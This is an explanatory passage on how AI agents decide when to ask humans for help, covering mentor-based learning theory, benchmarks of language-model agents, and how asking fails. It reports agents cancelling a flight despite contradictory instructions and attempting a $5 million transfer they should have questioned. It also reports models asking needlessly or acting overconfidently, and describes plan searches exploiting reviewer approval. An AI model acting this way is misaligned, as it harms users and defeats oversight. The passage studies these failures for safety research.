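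Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the models of the world with a measure of similarity between situations. They assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most proportional to how far apart the situations are. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent usually follows its best guess at that policy and occasionally asks for help at random to improve the guess. It also asks if no earlier request for help showed the mentor taking the proposed action in a similar enough situation.

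Plaut and colleagues prove that, without the assumption that the class is learnable, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. For example, an agent might face a million decisions spread over 10,000 kinds of situation, each kind with its own right answer out of two. A wrong answer carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. If the agent asks a thousand times, it still has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below one in 10,000.

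Under all these assumptions, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of steps T grows, and the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the mentor is very safe. The 2025 paper extends the method to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent, and improves the limit on questions. The table shows how these limits scale for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of dimensions is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation.

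| Dimensions | Share of steps spent asking, 2024 | Extra risk of catastrophe, 2024 | Share of steps spent asking, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 53% |

These are upper limits, so an agent might do better. But with ten dimensions, even the 2025 limit on asking takes about 10<sup>22</sup> steps to fall to 10 per cent. The agent has to ask in every region of the space of situations, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

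### Tests with language-model agents

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in such cases, then let the model act or ask a person. They estimated that GPT-5-mini would ask half the time when the rule was about 53 per cent accurate, and that the smaller GPT-5-nano would do so at about 91 per cent. For two other models the estimate was above 100 per cent, so they would usually ask even if the rule were perfect. Without the accuracy figure, the models were overconfident in 66 per cent of the comparisons.

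Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, decided correctly whether to ask a question 62 per cent of the time. Telling it that an error was four times as bad as a question raised this only to 64 per cent, but also letting it reason at length raised it to 79 per cent. After training on worked examples of how to calculate when to ask, it made practically no mistakes, even on a kind of decision it hadn't seen in training. But when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made up its own and its score fell to about 84 per cent. The training had taught it to apply the rule, but not the harder skill of estimating how likely it was to be wrong.

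*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of pairs right, and the average was 45.7 per cent. Models released after May 2026 may do better, but skill at completing tasks did not predict skill at knowing when to stop.

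The agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5 per cent of those tasks, against 61.8 per cent of tasks that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three attempted a $5 million transfer that they should have questioned, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74 per cent of the failures came after the agent had already seen it in a tool's output, so more information would not have helped in those cases.

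### When testing and asking fail

An adviser may be unable to judge a plan's outcome. Cohen and Hutter note that people might never cause a complicated disaster by accident, yet fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. Their mentor chooses actions and doesn't have to evaluate the agent's plans. In many real systems, a person approves plans instead, and approval becomes another proxy that a search can exploit. If a reviewer wrongly approves one bad plan in a hundred, and the errors are independent, a system that submits a hundred different bad plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved.

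The system also has to recognise when a case is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume it can measure the distance between situations perfectly, and compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Calculating the value of information doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculation uses the system's own error bar. In the opening example, a chooser who believed the error bar was 2 would refuse to give up 1 for a test that was really worth 7. A misspecified model can therefore make a system too confident to ask for help when it needs it.

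Finally, some tests can't be undone. The city can dig up a trial strip of mangroves, but a conservationist who releases moths on one small plot may never get them back. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* recommends judging an experiment's risk under every plausible hypothesis, with extra weight on the ones that would make it most harmful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the moths eat native plants and do 5 million euros of damage. The trial release has an expected cost of 500,000 euros, while feeding native plants to caged moths costs very little under either hypothesis. However, a conservationist who had never considered that the moths might eat native plants would have no reason to run the caged test.
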